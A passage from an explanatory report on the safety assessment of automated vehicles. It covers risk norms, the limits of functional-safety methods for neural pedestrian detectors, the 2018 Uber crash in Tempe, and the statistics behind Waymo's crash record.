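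Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing. Werling and colleagues imagine a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of these sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. To allow for the small sample, the researchers estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors will miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, rather than 1,000 encounters, to support the same estimate.

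For a first analysis, the paper assumes that the sensors fail independently, because they work in different ways. But if heavy spray hid one pedestrian in 10,000 from two sensors at once, the car would fail about ten times as often as the paper calculates. The 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a case.

### Limits that restrict how the car drives

Warg and colleagues argue that ISO 26262's hazard analysis does not suit automated driving, partly because analysts rate exposure as if it were fixed. For a car with a human driver, they can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive, but an automated car's decisions affect its exposure. For example, if a fault leaves a car with about half of its normal braking power, a human driver who expects full braking may hit someone. An automated car that detects the fault can drive more slowly and keep a longer distance, so it rarely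 needs the missing half.

A proposed quantitative risk norm limits accidents by setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. Developers divide all conceivable incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h, and give each type a maximum frequency. Suppose this type of collision is allowed once per million hours, and 70 percent of such collisions cause light injuries and 30 percent moderate ones. It then contributes 0.7 light and 0.3 moderate injuries per million hours. For each class of consequence, the total from all incident types must not exceed the norm's limit.

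This gives each type of accident a single budget for all its causes, from broken valves to poor camera perception. Programming errors count against the same budget, but a rigorous development process does not show how often they will occur. Warg and colleagues would still accept the ASIL criteria as evidence for these errors, so the budget is not purely numerical. They also consider it hardly acceptable for a system to meet the limit on deaths if every victim is a child, as in the pattern Koopman describes.

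*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind to restrict the vehicle's decisions while it drives. It takes account of the vehicle's current abilities, the conditions outside, statistics on other road users' behaviour, and how well those involved could still avert an accident. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren) explains the main step, in which developers estimate the probability of every relevant type of accident, compare it with the permitted frequency, and rule out driving decisions that would exceed it.

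An example with invented numbers shows how this can set a speed. Suppose the norm permits one light injury in 100,000 hours, one serious injury in a million and one death in ten million. Suppose also that on a certain street someone steps out in front of the car once in 1,000 hours. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) divides the time between such encounters by the permitted time between accidents. For deaths, this gives 1,000/10,000,000, so at most one encounter in 10,000 may be fatal.

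| Outcome when someone steps out | Permitted | At 30 km/h | At 40 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 1 in 100 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 30 |
| Serious injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 150 |
| Death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

If the norm limited only deaths, the car could drive at 40 km/h. The limits on injuries require a lower speed, and 30 km/h meets all three limits. Outside a school at closing time, people might step into the road ten times as often. The share of these incidents allowed to end in each kind of harm would then fall to a tenth, and even 30 km/h would be too fast.

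The 2026 article tests the framework in a simulation where a pedestrian crosses the road unexpectedly while another vehicle follows the car. An earlier version of the case study, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, shows why the following vehicle matters. The car may drive faster when nobody is behind it, because it can brake hard for the pedestrian. Hard braking with a vehicle close behind could cause a rear-end collision, so the car then has to plan for gentler braking and a lower speed. A fixed requirement for the brakes alone could not account for the following vehicle.

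The framework depends heavily on its predictions. If people step out ten times as often as the developers assumed, the car will injure about ten times as many as they calculated, even if its brakes and software work as designed. Gyllenhammar and colleagues want manufacturers to keep collecting data on the road to test such assumptions. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to extend the method to all relevant types of accident and find out whether it can handle the full complexity of an automated vehicle.

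## Why learned components do not fit the conventional method

A car that adjusts its speed to the risk of injuring someone still has to detect the person who steps out, and driverless cars normally use a learned component for this. A typical pedestrian detector is a neural network that receives a camera image and returns boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, but never write down what a person looks like. A training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until its boxes match the marks.

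Engineers developed functional safety for valves, brakes and hand-written programs. It relies on several assumptions that fit those parts fairly well but fit a trained detector rather badly.

### Specifying what a pedestrian is

Engineers can specify how hard a brake controller must brake for each pedal position, and a tester can compare any output with that specification. Nobody has a comparable definition of a pedestrian. "A human on foot" leaves out people in wheelchairs, and any rule about height, outline or clothing leaves out other pedestrians. The requirement "detect all pedestrians" does not tell a programmer which patterns of pixels count. In practice the training images serve as the specification, so the required behaviour is unclear in cases they do not cover. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists the lack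 of a prior specification among the main problems in verifying such systems.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) began with the general goal of detecting pedestrians, then varied their size, distance and direction, the brightness and the weather. The detector systematically missed children. With fog set to 50 percent, it missed them consistently but detected adults too late only occasionally. The fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian, which is far too few to estimate a failure rate but was enough to show that the trained detector hardly recognized children as pedestrians, although the requirement included them.

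The researchers turn each such failure into a more precise requirement, which developers may meet by using new data, choosing a different model or changing another part of the system. This is a sensible way to improve a specification, but it reveals only the gaps that somebody thinks to test for. For example, none of the five experiments concerned wheelchairs.

### Tracing a requirement to part of the design

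Safety engineers conventionally link each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. If a controller must release the brake within a tenth of a second, a reviewer can find the lines of code responsible and check what else depends on them. A learned component that must detect children has no such lines, because the weights that respond to a child also respond to adults, post boxes and shadows. Nobody can therefore inspect or repair the detection of children separately.

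Developers can try to trace behaviour to the training data instead. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images taken on clear days, which contained 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses. In tests in bad weather and at night, performance fell most for buses and remained fairly stable for cars. These results suggest that detectors may be weakest on whatever was rare in training.

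*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found a case where this reasoning fails. The study tested several pedestrian detectors and recorded the posture of the people they missed. People with straight arms were three times as common in the data as people with bent arms, yet the detectors missed a larger share of those with straight arms. A developer who had counted examples would have predicted the opposite. Counting examples is still useful, because a detector can hardly learn to recognise something absent from its data, but it does not replace a link from requirement to design.

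### Running every line of code

Under ISO 26262, testers exercise the branches of a program because a branch that the tests never run may contain a rule that nobody has checked. A neural network has very few branches and performs almost the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one picture of an empty road runs nearly all of the code.

Testers can count neurons instead of lines. A neuron in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. One measure of coverage counts a neuron as exercised once some test has given it a positive output. An invented detector with only two neurons shows the weakness of this measure. Its inputs are the height of a shape in metres and the shape's contrast with the background, from 0 to 1:

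- neuron A passes on the height minus 1;
- neuron B passes on the contrast minus 0.2;
- the detector reports a person if A and B add up to more than 0.5.

For an adult who is 1.8 metres tall and has a contrast of 0.3, the detector computes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and reports a person. This single test exercises every neuron. For a child who is 1.1 metres tall and has the same contrast, the detector computes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and misses the child. Both neurons are active in both cases, so the coverage measure does not detect the failure.

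A stricter test would cover every combination of active and inactive neurons, but 1,000 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits. Even this test would not distinguish the adult from the child in the example, because both activate the same neurons and differ only in how strongly those neurons respond.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured how much a detector's behaviour can change while its program stays the same. The study used YOLOv8x, a ready-made object detector, without changing its weights. The researchers chose a threshold, the lowest confidence score at which the system keeps a detection, so that the detector would miss no more than 20 percent of objects on clear days. At night, the same network with the same threshold missed 28 to 36 percent. Tests on daytime images alone would have run essentially the same code without revealing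 the higher miss rate.

### Adding a second detector

Redundancy makes a system much safer only if the channels fail independently. Two teams that build pedestrian detectors separately may still train them on the same public images, as happened with the detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. All of those detectors did worse on people whose arms were straight. They also did worse on people whose lower body was hidden, for example by a parked car, and missed more people seen from the side, which is how a driver sees somebody crossing the road. Adding a second detector from this group would help less than its average miss rate suggests.

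Weather can link the failures of two detectors even if their errors have nothing else in common. Suppose that fog is present in 5 percent of encounters with pedestrians, and that each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air and one in five in fog. On average, each then misses

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.011,

or about 1.1 percent. An engineer who multiplied the two averages would expect both detectors to miss the same pedestrian once in about 8,300 encounters. The correct calculation treats clear air and fog separately:

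0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002,

which is once in 500 encounters. Almost all of these double misses happen in fog, so testing mainly in clear air would not reveal them.

Using different kinds of sensor is more promising. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, compares a lidar detector, a camera detector and one that combines both. It scores them by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. At night, the scores for cars were 0.88 with lidar, 0.43 with cameras and 0.93 with both. Lidar supplies its own light, which probably explains much of the gap between lidar and cameras. But in another category, the scores were only 0.44 with lidar, 0.01 with cameras and 0.42 with both.

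These averages do not show whether the detectors failed on the same objects, which a redundancy calculation depends on. The researchers therefore also compare the best and worst detector in each scene. If all the detectors do badly, the scene itself is probably difficult, and adding another similar detector may not help. If only one does badly, its design is probably at fault.

### Driving in conditions that nobody tested

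A failure rate measured in one set of conditions holds only in similar conditions. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Mechanical parts have a related problem, since a valve that works at 20 degrees may stick at minus 20, but engineers know that temperature affects valves and can test the whole range. Nobody has a complete list of what affects a pedestrian detector, and its failure rate might change with a new camera or a fashion for long coats.

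Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on images from clear days. All five performed worse in fog, rain, snow and darkness, by up to 62.9 percent at night. The least robust detector kept, on average, about 69 percent of its clear-day performance in the other conditions. The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so different streets or cameras may explain part of the drop. Companies that operate cars at night presumably also train on night images, so the figures do not describe any particular fleet. They show that a detector can perform well on clear days and still be unfit for use at night.

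One remedy is to set a different confidence threshold for each kind of weather. With a single threshold for all weather, YOLOv8x missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. When Taylor and colleagues set separate thresholds, it stayed within the 20 percent budget in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, on a different dataset, staying within the budget meant 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, 117 per image is 1,170 false alarms a second. Other software can discard many of these by checking whether an object persists from one image to the next, but that takes time and may discard a real person. Separate thresholds also work only if the car recognises the weather, and the researchers' camera-based methods could not reliably detect fog.

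### What a confidence score measures

It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent probability that the box contains a person. This is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 are right, about half of those with a score of 0.5, and so on. Mahin and colleagues measure departures from this ideal by sorting detections into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that are correct. Suppose that 600 detections have an average score of 0.9 and 540 of them are correct, while another 400 have an average score of 0.6 and only 160 are correct. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error is

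0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

A low average calibration error can hide serious overconfidence in one kind of weather. Calibration also doesn't help with people the detector misses, because they get no bounding box and therefore no confidence score. Taylor and colleagues cite work by Kuzucu and others in which recalibration cut a detector's calibration error in fog from 18.5 to 10, but fog still made the detector less accurate.

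Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability that a box contains a person, not the probability that the person will be harmed. The risk to that person also depends on where she is going, how fast the car is moving and whether it can stop in time. The car may therefore have good reason to brake for a child directly ahead with a score of 0.05, but no reason to slow down for somebody behind a railing with a score of 0.99.

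Taylor and colleagues propose a rule that takes some account of consequences. Let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and p the calibrated probability that a box contains a real object. Discarding the box has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore keep the box if λp is at least 1 − p, which is the same as

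p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If λ is 99, the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 1 percent. The rule requires the designer to state how bad a miss is, which a fixed threshold does not require. But a single λ gives missing a pedestrian two metres ahead the same weight as missing a parked car at the end of the street. The rule also relies on the probabilities being calibrated. If fog causes the system to estimate 0.5 percent for boxes whose true probability is 5 percent, it will discard them all.

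### Small changes with large effects

Pressing a brake pedal slightly harder produces slightly more braking, so engineers can test a brake at a few pressures and assume that it behaves similarly in between. With a detector, a slight change in an image can determine whether it reports a person at all. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector stops reporting the person when the score falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

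In one case from *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians at night, a lamppost briefly came between the camera and a poorly lit person who was about to cross the road, and detection stopped immediately. Stance can matter too. The detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* missed significantly more people with their legs together than with their legs apart, and people often stand with their legs together while they wait to cross.

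Changes to the system itself cause a similar problem. After changing a few lines of ordinary code, engineers can work out which functions depend on them and concentrate their tests there. Retraining a network on extra pictures of children may alter all its weights, so it may detect children better and cyclists worse. Engineers then have to repeat the tests for every group of people, not just children.

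### Harm without a fault

A detector may miss a child in fog because of how it was trained, even when no part has broken and the software contains no programming error. Such dangers fall under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), rather than ISO 26262.

Analysts who use the standard look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person carrying a large mirror, that could expose a weakness and lead to dangerous behaviour. They classify scenarios by whether each is hazardous and whether the developers know about it. Developers can make a known hazardous scenario safer by improving the detector, adding a sensor or keeping the car away from places where it arises. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through varied tests in simulation and on the road. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios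 is low enough.

This approach suits learned components much better than a search for broken parts, and ISO/IEC notes that an annex to the standard deals with machine learning specifically. It is hard to decide when to stop looking, though. A month of testing without a new hazardous scenario may mean that few are left, or that the testers kept driving in similar places.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, and a human operator was behind the wheel. The road was dry and lit by street lights, but had no pedestrian crossing at that point. According to the NTSB, the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

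The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
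| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something that had just appeared. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could predict that a person would cross away from a marked crossing only if it continually classified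 that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt manoeuvre. Uber was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to take over, but the system did not warn her when the wait began. After that second, braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent the collision. The system was then designed only to sound a warning and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

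The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began, and it hit her at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the wait, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to reach full force. She might well have survived an impact at that speed.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its severity. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the video recordings of the operators.

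The unstable classification is the part of this sequence most likely to have come from learning. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, so a detector may well switch between labels. But people wrote the rule that discarded her earlier positions, left jaywalkers out of the predictions, and decided to delay the braking. A reviewer could have found all three of these problems by reading the design, without understanding the weights of a neural network.

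Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When Uber resumed testing, it changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on.

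Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside marked crossings. Uber's training prepared operators for this. Under ISO 21448, it was a known hazardous scenario, and Uber relied mainly on the operator to protect against it but hardly checked whether the operator was paying attention.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It said that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment and oversight, and by failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also listed the woman's crossing under the influence of drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB thus placed most of the responsibility on people and management, but the learned component may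 also have contributed, since a stable and correct classification might have given the system time to brake.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software, which kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for jaywalkers. In the simulation, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved her.

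### Ordinary software has some of the same problems

Some engineers object that conventional software never met these assumptions either. The Tempe crash supports their objection. Uber's written rules were incompletely specified, and the rule that discarded earlier positions must have run many times during 50,000 trips without anyone recognising how dangerous it was. Conventional software can also fail abruptly, as when a brake controller's counter overflows after 49.7 days and the controller stops working from one millisecond to the next.

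The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996, violated several of the assumptions at once. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, which flew a different path and never reached such a high horizontal speed so early. On Ariane 5, a number that depended on this speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup computer ran the same software and had already failed in the same way.

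The objection is right that the conventional assumptions are ideals, and a learned component should not have to meet a standard that written programs never reached. But written programs come closer to those ideals, and the difference is large for a component that has to prevent deaths. Engineers could find the faulty conversion in Ariane's code, explain why it failed and work out what a correction would do. Developers who discover that a detector misses children can add pictures of children, retrain it and test again, but they often can't explain the failure or predict what else the retraining will change.

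Trained networks recognise pedestrians far better than any rules people have written by hand. A fully understood detector that missed half of all pedestrians would be easier to analyse than a trained network but far more dangerous.

### Grading the uses of AI

Whether a learned component is acceptable depends partly on what it does. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI along two scales. The first is the usage level, which describes the component's role in safety. The table gives illustrative examples for a car.

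| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system and able to make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to brake for pedestrians |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system but unable to make its decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the brakes |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the braking program |
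| B2 | Used only during development, with no automatic decisions possible | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A network keeps a longer distance, so the emergency brake has less to do |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer chooses the music |

The other scale is the technology class, which depends on how far existing methods apply. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise the three classes in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Developers can build and review a Class I component with existing functional safety methods. These methods are not fully sufficient for Class II and do not work for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong to Class I. A pedestrian detector that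 controls the brakes has the most critical usage level, A1, and belongs to Class II at best.

The usage level is not always obvious. Flehmig and colleagues designed a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling, so that operators can act early. They assign the predictor to level D because it cannot interfere with a separate emergency shutdown, which uses no AI and closes the valves if the concentration becomes dangerous. But they also want the predictor to help operators avoid shutdowns, and ISO/IEC's own example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, so level C seems to fit better. The separate shutdown is still good protection, but a manufacturer has an incentive to choose the level with the fewest obligations.

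TR 5469 is non-binding guidance. It observes that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some prohibited it. According to the proposal for a successor, which BSI published for comment, this gap makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI in safety-critical systems.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. The first will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and for AI tools used in development, according to the German standards body DIN's project notice, *Artificial intelligence*. The second will give guidance and the third examples. National bodies had until 11 April 2026 to vote and comment on the committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues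 still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. Carmakers can already use ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), but manufacturers of other machines have no finished general specification for using a learned component to perform a safety function.

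## How much evidence a rare-accident limit requires

Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights how often it will fail to detect a child. The obvious alternative is to let the car drive and count its accidents. Minor collisions happen often enough to measure quickly, but fatal accidents are so rare that even a fleet much more dangerous than human drivers can go a long time without one.

### Three divided by the rate

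Suppose that a fleet has fatal accidents at a constant rate of r per mile, each independent of the others. Over n miles, it will have rn of them on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide the distance into k short stretches. The chance of an accident on any one stretch is rn/k, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rn/k)^k. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

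e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

Someone who wants to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r needs a record that a fleet with rate r would achieve by luck only 5 percent of the time. For a fleet without a fatal accident, this means

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3 and n = 3/r.

The fleet must therefore drive three times the average distance between accidents without having one.

| Limit | Accident-free operation needed |
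|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers) | 275 million miles |
| One death in ten million hours (the EU's indicative rate) | 30 million hours |
| One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites RAND for the American figures. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. For the European rate, 100 shuttles working ten hours a day would need 82 years.

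One fatal accident during the test raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, and two raise it to 6.3/r. Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it takes 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 43. A gap of 11 is barely large enough to be unlikely by chance.

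The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. If the fleet moves to a foggier city or gets new software, the miles it drove before the change may no longer count as evidence.

### Warnings from 1993 and 2016

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied the aviation limit to software. Testing a single computer for the required 3 billion hours would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected the shortcut of multiplying the failure probabilities of several separately written programs, because confirming that failures are independent at such low rates would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

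In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that if we know nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand, and it runs for t hours without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify little confidence about the next million. Evidence of careful development can help, but they doubted that it could make up a gap of several orders of magnitude.

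*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar arithmetic to cars and concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a RAND statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016).

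Waymo's fleet has since outgrown the one assumed in this forecast. By June 2026 it had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, and it now adds roughly 50 million every three months. Injuries are common enough that this mileage allows useful comparisons. But Kalra and Paddock were mainly concerned with proving safety before release, and they are still right about that. Waymo collected most of these miles while already carrying passengers among other road users, so the record could not have justified the decision to start carrying them.

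### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares its driverless miles with human driving in five cities and counts crashes regardless of fault. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82 percent fewer with any injury. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| City | Million miles | Serious or fatal: Waymo / humans | Reduction | Any injury: Waymo / humans | Reduction |
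|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 90% | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 94% | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 / 0.15 | 100% | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 / 0.17 | 100% | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 / 0.22 | 100% | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 95% | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% |

The reductions of 100 percent are weak evidence. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes on average over the same distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

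Results also differ by type of crash. The next table compares Waymo's injury crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same mileage.

| Type of crash | Humans (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
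| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo, and better software in the Waymo can prevent only some of these collisions.

The human figures come from police reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding freeway driving. Waymo starts with rates for the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's record counts crashed vehicles per mile, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

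Drivers do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report every injury crash to the federal regulator, NHTSA. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the number reported to police by 0.68. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious crashes or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers slightly.

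### What three serious crashes establish

The published rates imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Three is a small number, and another fleet with the same risk might have had one or six.

A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much this matters. If the fleet's risk were high enough to produce 8.8 such crashes on average, it would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. If its risk were low enough to produce 0.62 on average, it would have three or more only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives

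0.62/58 = 1 percent and 8.8/58 = 15 percent.

The fleet's rate is therefore between 1 and 15 percent of the human rate, and luck cannot plausibly explain the difference. The larger uncertainty is in the human figure of 58, which depends on the drivers and streets chosen for comparison. But that figure would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include the human rate.

### An independent count

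Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies behind these figures. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. An expert quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said no one else had taken on the work.

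In a July 2026 study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They removed trivial crashes from the driverless total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. To do this, they read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

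The comparison counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own result. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

The two analyses agree much less about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while theirs is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 is presumably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where it drives, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's choice seems fairer for a taxi fleet.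 If its benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco were also 3.6 times too high, human drivers would have had about 34 serious crashes in the five cities instead of 58, and Waymo's rate would still be at least 74 percent lower than the human rate.

Even the IIHS study is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model identified this in only seven. Human readers may do better, but they depend on the same wording.

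### Deaths alone

As far as press reports show, Waymo's driverless cars were involved in two fatal crashes in the five cities before the end of June 2026. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the cars (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck and killed the motorcyclist and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025).

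A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's analysis covers an earlier period and does not include Dallas. In November, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026). Phoenix is one of the five cities in the analysis, but this crash also happened after the period it covers.

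When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, divided that distance by the number of deaths. Zipper reported that this gave one death per 64 million miles, worse than the average of about 80 million for American drivers. By June 2026 the same calculation gave one per 136 million, better than average. The result changed from worse to better than average within nine months even though the number of deaths stayed the same, so this measure is not yet very informative.

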